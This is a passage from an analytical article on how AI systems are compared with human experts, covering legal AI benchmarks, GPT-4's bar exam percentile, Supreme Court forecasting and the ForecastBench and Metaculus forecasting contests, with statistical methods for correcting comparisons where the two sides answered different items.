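| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% | 78.0% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 72.1% | 77.2% |
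| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% | Not entered |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% | Not entered |
| Research in EDGAR, a database of US company filings | 70.1% | Not entered | Not entered |
| **Average of the tasks entered** | **67.9%** | **77.5%** | **79.5%** |
| **Average of the first four tasks** | **67.9%** | **80.6%** | **79.5%** |

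Vals AI describes CoCounsel's 79.5% as the highest average in the study, but Harvey's average is lower only because it includes redlining, Harvey's worst task, which CoCounsel did not enter. On the four tasks both entered, Harvey is ahead by 1.1 points. That difference is not statistically significant, so the scores do not show which product is better.

A product can also rank first because it had no competitors. Oliver, from the startup Vecflow, was the only AI product entered for EDGAR research, where it scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%. The lawyers' 15-point lead is therefore over Oliver alone, and the other three products might have done better or worse.

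CoCounsel's choice of tasks probably does not explain its overall lead over the lawyers. The lawyers averaged 67.9% both on CoCounsel's four tasks and on all seven, so those four were not unusually hard for lawyers. CoCounsel would have tied the lawyers over all seven tasks if it had averaged 52.4% on the three it skipped. The best AI scores on those three were all higher, at 77.8%, 65.0% and 55.2%.

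The lead varies greatly by task, however. According to LawSites, the report credits CoCounsel with a lead of more than 10 points over the lawyers, averaged across its four tasks. CoCounsel led by 27 points on summaries and 2 on data extraction, but it was 2 points behind on chronologies, so the average is of little use to a law firm that wants help with chronologies.

Picking the best AI score for each task can mislead in a similar way. According to the summary that Artificial Lawyer reprints, the AI tools "collectively surpassed" the lawyers on four tasks, including data extraction. Harvey and CoCounsel did beat the lawyers at data extraction, but the participants' average was 70.5%, lower than the lawyers' 71.1%. That average appears to include the lawyers, because the average for redlining is higher than the best AI score on that task. Whether or not it includes them, the AI products must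 have averaged slightly less than the lawyers at data extraction. Harvey's four-point lead over the lawyers on that task is not statistically significant if the two scores are treated as independent.

### Withdrawing after seeing the results

LexisNexis, one of the largest legal information companies, also took part in the first study but withdrew its product from all seven tasks after the report was written. Vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, as long as Vals AI made the withdrawal public, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. LexisNexis said that a major upgrade had made the results out of date.

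That may well be the real reason, but letting companies withdraw after seeing their scores can bias the results even if every score is accurate. Suppose many products are exactly as good as the lawyers, who score 70%, and luck moves each product's score up or down with a standard deviation of 4 points. If every company with a score below 70% withdraws, the remaining products will average about 73.2%. Readers would see only products that beat the lawyers, although none is better.

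Withdrawn scores are what statisticians call "missing not at random", because a company's decision to withdraw can depend on its score. When a withdrawal is published, readers learn that a score is missing but not what it was. Vals AI could prevent the bias by requiring companies to commit before testing, though fewer might then take part.

### The October 2025 legal research report

Vals AI tested legal research separately in its second report, *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms wrote 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. Three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers received every question. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. No company could improve its average by skipping a type of question, so the ranking is easier to interpret than the February ranking.

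However, the largest companies were missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. In *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), Artificial Lawyer suggests that big brands have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only 1%.

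| Participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

Accuracy counted for half of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the four AI products between 74% and 78%. The missing companies do not affect that comparison. But Counsel Stack's first place does not show that it is the best legal research product on the market, because the test did not include the products most lawyers use.

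Vals AI gave no points for missing answers, so abstaining could not raise a product's score. Counsel Stack returned no answer to four questions, and Midpage returned none to three.

Another of the report's findings does not fit these scores. Vals AI writes that the AI products' average was higher than the lawyers' score on 150 questions, or 75%, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. If the lawyers were ahead on the other quarter, the overall AI lead should be:

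**0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points**

But the reported lead is only 5 to 9 points. Ties cannot explain the discrepancy, because they would make the expected lead larger. The 31 points may be an average over only some of the 150 questions. Until Vals AI explains the figure, the overall scores are a better guide to the size of the lead.

### Which lawyers, and how they worked

Vals AI's 2025 legal research report presents its human baseline as the work of "the average lawyer, unaided by generative AI". The lawyers all came from one US law firm and were experienced in legal research. They were a reasonable comparison group for research work but not a random sample of lawyers, and Vals AI does not say how many there were.

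The lawyers could use any research tool without generative AI and had two weeks, averaging about 23 minutes per question. Artificial Lawyer argues that they would have done much better with strong incentives and a supervising partner to send back weak answers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on LawGeex's test, made the opposite point about that study. She said its lawyers were fully focused on the task, so the result might understate what a busy legal department would gain from AI. Both arguments are plausible, because lawyers do routine work in a hurry and important work under review. A baseline has to match one of these situations, and anyone making a claim from it should say which.

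The grading also affected the lawyers' scores. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The AI products explained the general rule and its exceptions, and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers gave a short answer without analysing the exceptions and scored 18%. Vals AI thinks lawyers tend to write more briefly and often received only partial credit for correct answers. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products. Some of the AI's lead may therefore reflect more complete answers, which matter more to some clients than to others.

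Another question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers scored 100% on it, and the AI products scored between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised that it concerned securities, while some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question. In practice, a client could have clarified this in one sentence, but the test allowed no follow-up questions.

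The test also missed an important weakness of AI because it did not include research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the test, told Artificial Lawyer that this is where public chatbots have caused the big problems. Vals AI counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which court documents prepared with AI contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis. The result therefore supports a claim about how well AI answers research questions, but that claim does not extend to preparing a case for court.

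In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published results for 23 models on helping people with civil legal problems (EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*). The models met 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. This range measures the models against a checklist, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer would have met more of the criteria.

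### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Current models are far more capable, so the score is now of historical interest, but the dispute about it shows how much a result can depend on who is chosen for comparison.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) calculated GPT-4's percentile within several groups of test-takers. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so GPT-4's percentile changed with the group even though its score of about 297 stayed the same.

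| People GPT-4 is compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | Near the 90th | – |
| July test-takers | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

Most people take the exam for the first time in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. Repeat test-takers tend to score lower, so the same score beats a larger share of the February group.

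A simple example reproduces most of the drop. Suppose GPT-4 beats 62% of first-time test-takers and 95% of repeaters. If repeaters make up 80% of the February group and 20% of the July group, then:

February: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 62 = 88.4%

July: 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 62 = 68.6%

Leaving out the people who failed lowers GPT-4's percentile further, because GPT-4 passed and so outscored all of them. If 27% of first-time test-takers fail, 73 of every 100 pass, and GPT-4 outscores 35 of those 73, or 48%.

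The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The disputed percentile may not have come from them, since Fast Company Middle East reports that their paper gave none and that OpenAI may have inferred it.

The best comparison group depends on the claim. Martínez generally recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the claim is about actual lawyers (New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). The February group would be appropriate only for claims about February test-takers. Even those who passed are mostly new lawyers, and the exam tests only part of what lawyers do.

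The essays are probably closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are, and on the essays GPT-4 beat only about 15% of the people who passed. The "top 10%" headline was therefore much more favorable than the figure most relevant to legal practice.

### Comparisons with law professors and exam candidates in 2026

In a more recent Stanford study of newer models, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026). They also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers (*Invitation to cheat*, Scottish Legal News).

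Professors are a demanding baseline for explaining contract law, and here they rated their own profession's work below the AI's. However, the 3,000 comparisons cover only 40 questions, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. If all the comparisons were independent, the AI's 75% share of wins would have a standard error of 0.8 points. If that share varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Even then, the AI's lead would be far too large to result from a chance selection of questions.

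The more important limits are that the study covered only contract law and that a preference for one written explanation over another does not show which would help a student learn more, or how practising lawyers would compare with AI when advising a client.

In Thailand, researchers gave eight models and a group of people the same three bar exam essay questions (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 2026). The people had three hours, wrote by hand and could not use electronic aids. The models had no search or other tools, and the researchers copied their answers into the same booklets. Three examiners each graded one question for all 50 participants, without knowing that any were AIs.

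In this design, lawyers and AI answer the same questions without outside sources. This excludes legal research, which takes up much of a lawyer's time and which current AI systems do with search tools. The results can therefore support claims about how well lawyers and AI answer from memory, but not about how well they perform when working as they normally do.

### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

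*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004) describes an older project with the opposite pattern of coverage, in which a model forecast every case and each expert forecast only a few. Before the US Supreme Court heard arguments in its term starting in October 2002, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn collected forecasts of whether it would affirm or reverse the lower court in each case.

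The statistical model was trained on 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used only six facts about each case, such as the court it came from, the area of law and the type of party appealing. It reached each forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, it predicted that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse whenever the lower court's decision was liberal.

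The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. The researchers asked each expert about one or more cases in their own field. Experts could read anything they liked but did not discuss their forecasts with other experts assigned the same case.

The court heard 76 cases, and the researchers could score 68 of them. The model got 51 right (75.0%). The experts made 171 forecasts on these cases and got 101 right (59.1%). The difference between the model and the experts was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

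The model made one forecast per case, but a case with three experts counted three times as much in the experts' total as a case with one. If hard cases tended to have more experts, the experts' average would look too low.

Martin and colleagues therefore also counted the majority view on each case. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and two experts disagreed in the other seven. If every case counts equally and no case had more than three experts, the published totals imply that the experts' accuracy was between 51.2% and 64.0%. The upper limit applies if the experts disagreed only in the seven ties: (40 + 7 × 0.5) / 68 = 64.0%.

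| How the experts' forecasts are counted | Experts right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast equally | 59.1% | 75.0% |
| Every case equally | 51.2% to 64.0% | 75.0% |
| Majorities, with ties counted as wrong | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| Majorities, with ties left out | 65.6% | 72.1% to 83.6% |

The last row compares the two sides on the same 61 cases. The paper does not give the model's score on those cases, but at most seven of the model's 51 correct forecasts could have been on the ties, so it got between 44 and 51 of the 61 right.

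The model stays ahead in every row, so uneven coverage did not create its lead. But the first p-value overstates the evidence that the lead was more than luck. With ties counted as wrong, the p-value for majorities is 0.067. If a third expert had settled each tie with the experts' usual accuracy, the majorities would have got 64.7% right, and the p-value would be 0.262. These tests also treat the model and the experts as separate samples, although both forecast the same cases. A paired test would need the case-by-case results.

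The eight excluded cases could not have reversed the result either. The court dismissed three without an opinion and split evenly on two, and the researchers could not clearly classify the outcomes of the other three. Even if the model had been wrong and the expert majority right on all three unclear cases, the model would still have led 51 to 43 across 71 cases.

The choice of what to predict did affect which side won. On the votes of individual justices, the experts were right 67.9% of the time and the model 66.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The model predicted Justice O'Connor's votes much better than the experts did, and because her vote often decided the case, this helped the model more on case outcomes than on individual votes.

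The result also depended on the mix of cases. Experts did significantly better than the model on the eight cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. In one, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. A term with many more such cases could have favoured the experts.

The researchers posted both sides' forecasts online before the arguments, but later found a bug in the code that turned the model's branches into forecasts. They corrected the model's forecasts and scored only the corrected versions. Scoring the original ones as well would have shown whether the correction affected the result.

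The model's complete coverage of that term did not extend to later ones. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) points out that the model worked only when the same nine justices all took part. Those nine last sat together in 2005. In any comparison on later cases, the experts could still have made forecasts, but the model could not.

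## Correcting for missing overlap

Researchers often find out only after a study has ended that the AI and the humans answered different items. By then they usually can't collect the missing answers, but they can try to estimate how those answers would have changed the result. Every correction except worst-case bounds relies on an assumption about the items that one or both sides left out, and those bounds are usually too wide to be of much use.

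### Reweighting by type of item

In the 1,000-item example, the AI and the humans both answered 400 of the 800 routine items, where the AI leads by 5 points, and 20 of the 200 unusual ones, where it trails by 20. Pooling these shared items gives the AI a misleading 3.8-point lead. Weighting the two results by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of routine and unusual items in the full set, gives a tie.

The corrected figure is less precise. If the two sides' errors are independent, the standard error of the AI's lead rises from about 2.3 to 3.6 points. To get the squared standard error, an analyst adds up the following for each type of item:

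**weight² × variance of d / number of shared items**

Routine items contribute 0.8² × 0.2175 / 400 = 0.00035 to the variance, and unusual ones contribute 0.2² × 0.46 / 20 = 0.00092. The 20 unusual items therefore account for almost three quarters of the variance. If the two sides had shared 100 unusual items, the standard error would be back at 2.3 points.

Reweighting also requires knowing the mix of items in the target set. That is easy when organisers draw items from a list, but nobody has a list of all the contracts that lawyers review. The human would be 2.5 points ahead if unusual items made up 30% of the work, but the AI would be ahead by the same margin if they made up 10%.

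The shared items of each type must also be typical of that type. Using narrower types makes this more plausible but leaves fewer shared items in each. For example, six topics, four deadline lengths and three levels of popularity make 72 types. With 420 shared items, each type would have fewer than six on average, and some would probably have none.

### Weighting by the chance of being answered

Instead of sorting items into groups, an analyst can estimate each item's chance of ending up in the overlap set, then weight each shared item by one divided by that chance. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. In the example, the chance was 400/800 = 50% for a routine item and 20/200 = 10% for an unusual one. Each shared routine item therefore stands for 2 items, and each shared unusual item for 10:

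**(400 × 2 × 0.05 − 20 × 10 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0**

The answer is the same as before, because in this example the chance that both sides answered an item depends only on its type. The method is more useful when many characteristics matter. The analyst then fits a statistical model to all the items, shared or not, that uses topic, deadline, popularity and other characteristics to predict which ones both sides answered. This avoids splitting the data into 72 groups, but the model's estimates may be wrong. If it estimated the chance for unusual items at 20% instead of 10%, each would count for only 5 items, and the AI would have a false lead of 2.2 points.

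Very small chances of being shared make the result unstable, even when they are estimated correctly. An item with a 1% chance of being shared counts for 100 items, or a tenth of this target set. If the AI got that one item right and the human got it wrong, the AI's lead would grow by 10 points. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the result steadier but brings back some of the bias. Reweighting the shared items cannot make up for items that had no chance of being shared, such as ForecastBench's combination questions.

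The method also fails when the chance of answering an item depends on something the data do not record. In an earlier version of the example, the human answered only the 400 routine items she felt surest of. Her chance of answering was 100% for those items and zero for the other 400. But the analyst sees only that she answered half of the routine items, and so gives each one she answered a weight of 2. This produces the same false 8-point human lead as reweighting by type.

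### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing items can fill them in with the worst possible results for the AI, then with the best. If answers are simply right or wrong, the paired difference on an item can't be below −1 or above +1. The 42% of items that both sides answered contribute 0.42 × 0.038 = 0.016 to the average over the target set. The missing 58% contribute between −0.58 and +0.58, so the limits are:

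**0.016 − 0.58 = −0.564 and 0.016 + 0.58 = +0.596**

The AI could therefore be as much as 56.4 points behind or 59.6 points ahead. The width of this range depends only on the share of items missing. It is still 20 points when the AI and the humans each answered 90% of the target set, and adding more items of the same kind would not narrow it.

The range shrinks if the analyst also uses answers that only one side gave. Suppose the AI answered all 1,000 items and got 820 right. The human got 354 of the 420 shared items right, so her total over all 1,000 is between 354 and 934.

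| What the analyst knows or assumes | AI's lead over the whole target set |
|---|---|
| The 420 shared items only | −56.4 to +59.6 points |
| Also the AI's answers to the other 580 | −11.4 to +46.6 points |
| Also that the human would do no better on the other 580 than on the 420 | −2.3 to +46.6 points |

The assumption in the last row is often plausible, since people tend to skip questions outside their field. It would be wrong if they skipped easy items because they seemed not worth the time.

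An analyst can also ask how different the missing items would have to be to change the verdict. The AI's 3.8-point lead on the shared items would be cancelled out if the human led by an average of 0.016 / 0.58 = 0.028, or 2.8 points, on the rest. That is a small difference, so the AI's lead deserves little trust.

Bounds can show which side did better when the gap is large enough. In the study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the doctors would have reached only 48% even if they had correctly diagnosed every case they didn't attempt, far below the AI's 84%. But if the two sides answered no items in common and there is no other information, the bounds are −1 and +1, which rule nothing out. This problem arises when comparing the superforecasters who took part in ForecastBench in 2024 with the AI models released since.

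### Adjusting for question difficulty

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, analysts usually fit a two-way model:

**score = forecaster effect + question effect + error**

With Brier scores, a skilled forecaster has a low forecaster effect and a difficult question has a high question effect. Economists use the same kind of model to separate what workers and employers each contribute to wages. The analyst estimates all the effects together, and two forecasters with no questions in common can still be compared if a third forecaster links them. Here is a hypothetical case:

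| Forecaster | Score on first question set | Score on second question set |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI model | – | 0.17 |

On raw scores, the superforecasters lead the newer model by 0.07. But the older model did 0.06 worse on the second set than on the first, so the two-way model treats the second set as 0.06 harder. After that adjustment, the superforecasters lead by only 0.01. Without the older model, nobody could tell whether the second set was harder or the newer model was worse.

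Linking the comparison through the older model adds noise, because the result of 0.01 is the difference between two estimates, the superforecasters' lead of 0.04 over the older model and the newer model's lead of 0.03. If each lead has a standard error of 0.01 and their errors are independent, the result has a standard error of about 0.014, and longer chains of comparisons add more noise.

Exam designers face a similar problem when pupils sit different versions of an exam, since one version may be harder. They therefore put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions. If two groups do equally well on the anchor items but one does worse on the rest, its version was probably harder. The anchor items link different groups of people, much as the shared forecaster in the table links different sets of questions.

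For right-or-wrong answers, exam designers often assume that the log odds of a right answer equal the pupil's ability minus the item's difficulty. A pupil whose ability is 1 above an item's difficulty then has a 73% chance of getting it right.

The two-way model assumes that no forecaster has a particular advantage on some questions. If the superforecasters beat the older model by 0.04 on the first set, they should also beat it by 0.04 on the second. When that assumption fails, comparisons on shared items and difficulty adjustment both give wrong results.

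Suppose the older model scored 0.20 on the second set partly because its knowledge was out of date, and would have scored 0.18 with current knowledge. The second set is then only 0.04 harder, and the superforecasters' true lead over the newer model is 0.03. In the two-way model, the older model's decline was counted as extra question difficulty, which made the newer model look better than it was.

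There is evidence that advantages vary from question to question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) compared language models' forecasts with and without news articles. The articles improved accuracy in some subject areas and reduced it in others, where the models made mistakes such as giving too much weight to rumours or recent events. Whether news helps a model therefore depends on the subject, which a single forecaster effect for each version of the model can't describe.

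The choice of adjustment matters only when forecasters answered different questions. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, whose researchers also develop forecasting systems, shows that if everyone answered the same questions, subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score leaves the ranking unchanged. It confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds where all the models in a round had answered the same market questions.

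### How ForecastBench links 2024 to 2026

For July 2024, Karger and colleagues could compare scores without adjustment because the 39 superforecasters together covered all 200 questions in the human set, and every model answered the same 200. Each question had at least three superforecaster forecasts, and the average was about eight.

The superforecasters' results have not been updated since. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and later models share no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues describe GPT-4.5's standing relative to the superforecasters as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". In October 2025 they introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which they say allows a fair comparison of any two forecasters, even with no questions in common, but this is true only if the assumption of the statistical model behind the score holds.

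On data-series questions, ForecastBench fits the two-way model. This links the superforecasters to AI models that answered the same questions in 2024, those models to others that took part alongside them later, and so on up to the present. According to Dominus, a model stops counting towards the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. This limits the effect of outdated knowledge, but it also means that linking July 2024 to summer 2026 takes at least two generations of models.

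Some ageing can still affect the estimates within that year. Suppose models' scores worsen by 0.01 a year as their knowledge ages. The two-way model will count this as an increase in question difficulty, and an AI model that enters after two years will look about 0.02 better against the superforecasters than it should. GPT-4.5's whole deficit in October 2025 was 0.02. Adding more AI models to the chain would reduce the noise but not this bias, because they all age. The real effect may be much smaller, since ForecastBench's prompts include the current value of each data series.

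On market questions, the tournament board compares forecasters who answered different questions by measuring each against the market. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from each forecaster's Brier score. The superforecasters have an adjusted score of −0.0173 on their 57 resolved questions. The AI entries' adjusted scores come from other questions, in some cases more than 3,000.

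This link is short, and the market has a price for every question. But the comparison assumes that the superforecasters would have beaten the market by the same margin on the AI's questions, and that markets are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If markets have improved, the AI is at a disadvantage because the superforecasters' old margin is harder to match, and if they have got worse, it has an advantage.

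ForecastBench fills in a forecast for each question a model skips. In 2024, Karger and colleagues used the crowd's forecast for market questions and 50% for data-series questions. They acknowledged that some might find using the crowd's forecast too generous, and it was, because few models forecast as well as the crowd. This didn't affect the top models, which had answered every question. Models now have to answer at least 95% of the questions to be ranked, and ForecastBench fills in 50% for the rest.

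### The simulation test

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its adjustment on simulated data, where the forecasters' true ranking is known. Dominus gives the rank correlation between the true ranking and each scoring method's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
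| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

In a list of 100 forecasters without ties, a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 12 places, and 0.64 to about 24. Adjusting for difficulty is therefore much better than not adjusting, but it can still put a forecaster many places from the correct rank.

The simulation is weaker evidence on whether AI has caught up with the superforecasters, because they are a single entry from a single round and the lead in dispute is small. Some scenarios sensibly varied how far the market's difficulty differed from the forecasters' difficulty. But a simulation can only cover the mismatches its designers thought of, and nobody knows how people's advantages over AI are spread across questions that people never answered.

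Comparing adjusted results from different dates also requires care. Kučinskas and colleagues reported that the superforecasters' overall score was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. A harder question pool also shrinks the gaps on the Brier Index. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price on market questions fell from 3.99 to 3.34 points, although their adjusted score did not change.

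### The claim of parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. In March it had projected from its trend lines that parity would come in the spring of 2027, with wide margins of error. The announcement relied on tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters.

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
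|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute calls these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But finding no difference is good evidence of parity only if the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter.

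Dominus's figures for market questions are too imprecise to show whether the superforecasters or Cassi AI's system forecast better. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for the system. The two answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent, which gives the system's lead of 0.0047 a standard error of about 0.012. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to an AI lead of 0.029.

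If another AI's scores varied as much as Cassi AI's but only equalled the market price's on average, it would score 0.0173 worse than the superforecasters. That is 1.4 standard errors, so a test would find no significant difference. On market questions alone, an AI could therefore have none of the superforecasters' advantage over the market and still be statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute's overall comparison also includes the data-series questions, which are more numerous but depend on the longer chain of models.

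The institute acknowledged most of this, warning that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. "Likely parity" is a reasonable description of its estimates, provided readers understand that either side could also have a moderate lead.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a direct comparison, which needs no difficulty adjustment. Metaculus's Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This makes the institute's conclusion more believable, although the people and systems were different.

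### Objections to the old baseline

Good Judgment replied that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement" instead of a live competitor. The baseline's age doesn't bias the comparison if superforecasters are as good now as they were in 2024 and the adjustment is accurate. However, superforecasters may have improved since then, especially since they can now use AI. The 2024 baseline doesn't measure how well they forecast with today's tools.

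Good Judgment's April article raises a stronger objection. The superforecasters answered the data-series questions without preparation, but developers now know the question formats and the databases behind them, and can tune their systems to both. Adjusting for difficulty can't remove this advantage, because the two-way model includes it in its estimate of a system's skill. The systems may be really better at answering ForecastBench's questions, but that skill may not carry over to other questions.

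Good Judgment also considers eight forecasts per question too few. Its smallest commissions typically use 16 or more superforecasters, who can update their forecasts and have others challenge them. A commenter on Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a group.

Both complaints are reasonable. The baseline is a median of several forecasts, so it is harder to beat than a single superforecaster, but probably easier than a full Good Judgment team. The second complaint doesn't apply to Cassi AI's system, which also combines forecasts from several models.

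### The August 2026 check on live data

Difficulty adjustment on market questions is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market does not depend on the question. In August 2026, Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the edge did depend on the question.

When the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore did better relative to the market on questions that the market got badly wrong. They can get some of this relative improvement without skill, just by being cautious. If the market gives an event 95%, a cautious forecaster gives it 85%, and it doesn't happen, the market scores 0.9025 and the forecaster a better 0.7225.

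Dominus's second method avoids this problem because it groups questions by how close the market price was to 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster's edge over the market was 0.035 larger in the least certain group than in the most certain one. That difference is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so an unusual mix of questions could have made the superforecasters look much better or worse than they were.

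However, reweighting their questions to match the full pool made little difference. The calculation grouped questions into types by market price band and required an estimate of how a strong forecaster's edge varies between bands. Dominus took this estimate from the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market. Among those entries, the extreme groups differed by only 0.013.

Reweighting moved the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. A larger share of their questions had mid-range prices than in the full pool, and a smaller share had near-certain ones, but the effects almost cancelled out. Only an extreme mismatch could account for Cassi AI's lead of 0.0047. The best and worst groups differed by 0.013, so about 36% of the superforecasters' questions would have had to be in the worst group instead of the best.

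Vaticinus Research checked the question mix another way, by measuring how much each group's forecasts added to the market price. On its log-likelihood scale, zero means the forecasts added nothing. The superforecasters scored about 0.09 and the models close to zero. When *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* rescored both groups on the same questions, the result was still 0.087. But only the 2024 round has human forecasts, so this check can't cover newer models.

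Neither check covers the data-series questions, which make up half of the overall score. An error there would be harder to detect, because these questions have no market price to compare the forecasts with.

### The new human round

The institute said in July that superforecasters would take part again in autumn 2026. It had apparently published no results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July post for ForecastBench.

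Good Judgment expects another one-off round to "merely reset the clock", because the new baseline will start to go out of date as soon as the next models appear. That is true, but the round would also be the first direct test of the difficulty adjustment. The current leaderboard implies that superforecasters and the best AI systems would score about the same on shared questions. If one side is clearly ahead, either the adjustment was biased or the superforecasters' accuracy has changed since 2024. Having some superforecasters work without AI tools would help distinguish these explanations.

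## Planning the shared set before anyone answers

Organisers can avoid having to adjust for difficulty by deciding in advance which questions both sides will answer. Metaculus has done this since July 2024 in a series of contests, now called FutureEval, between forecasting bots and its Pros.

### How the contests work

Each season the bots receive several hundred questions, and ten Pros receive about a hundred of the same ones. In spring 2026, the bots got 327 questions and the Pros got 100 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The outcomes are still unknown when the bots and Pros answer, so neither side can look them up. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

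The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that time. The scores use the forecasts in place when the question closed, so both sides had the same deadline. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast would still have used older information than the bots.

Wilson and Bash explain that Metaculus keeps the Pros' tournament private so that bots can't copy the Pros' forecasts. The Pros can see one another's forecasts and discuss them.

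Metaculus also published its method before the first season ended. It planned to compare one team of top bots with the Pros, using only questions that both had answered, and specified the score and the statistical test. Metaculus explained that once the results are in, an analyst can usually find a scoring method that supports the answer they prefer.

When Metaculus published its plan, results were already available on up to 47 of the eventual 113 weighted questions that Pros and bots shared, and the post used them as examples. Metaculus later wrote that it had laid out the method "before the resolutions were known", but this is true of only part of the set. It should have published the method before the first question opened, which would have removed any doubt.

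### The head-to-head score

Metaculus measures the gap between the two teams with a head-to-head score, a paired difference based on the logarithm of the probabilities:

**head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)**

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A positive score favours the bots, a negative score favours the Pros, and zero means both gave that outcome the same probability.

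Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. The Pros risk more because they are more confident. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome a 30% chance and the Pros gave it 20%, so the score is 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +40.5.

This score has no upper or lower limit, so a single question can decide a comparison. Late in the first season, one of Metaculus's own bots, mf-bot-3, ranked 40th among the bots but first in head-to-head comparisons with the Pros. It had given a 1% chance to an event that the median bot put at 62%, and the event happened. The Pros had not forecast on that question, so the bot's error did not count in its comparison with them.

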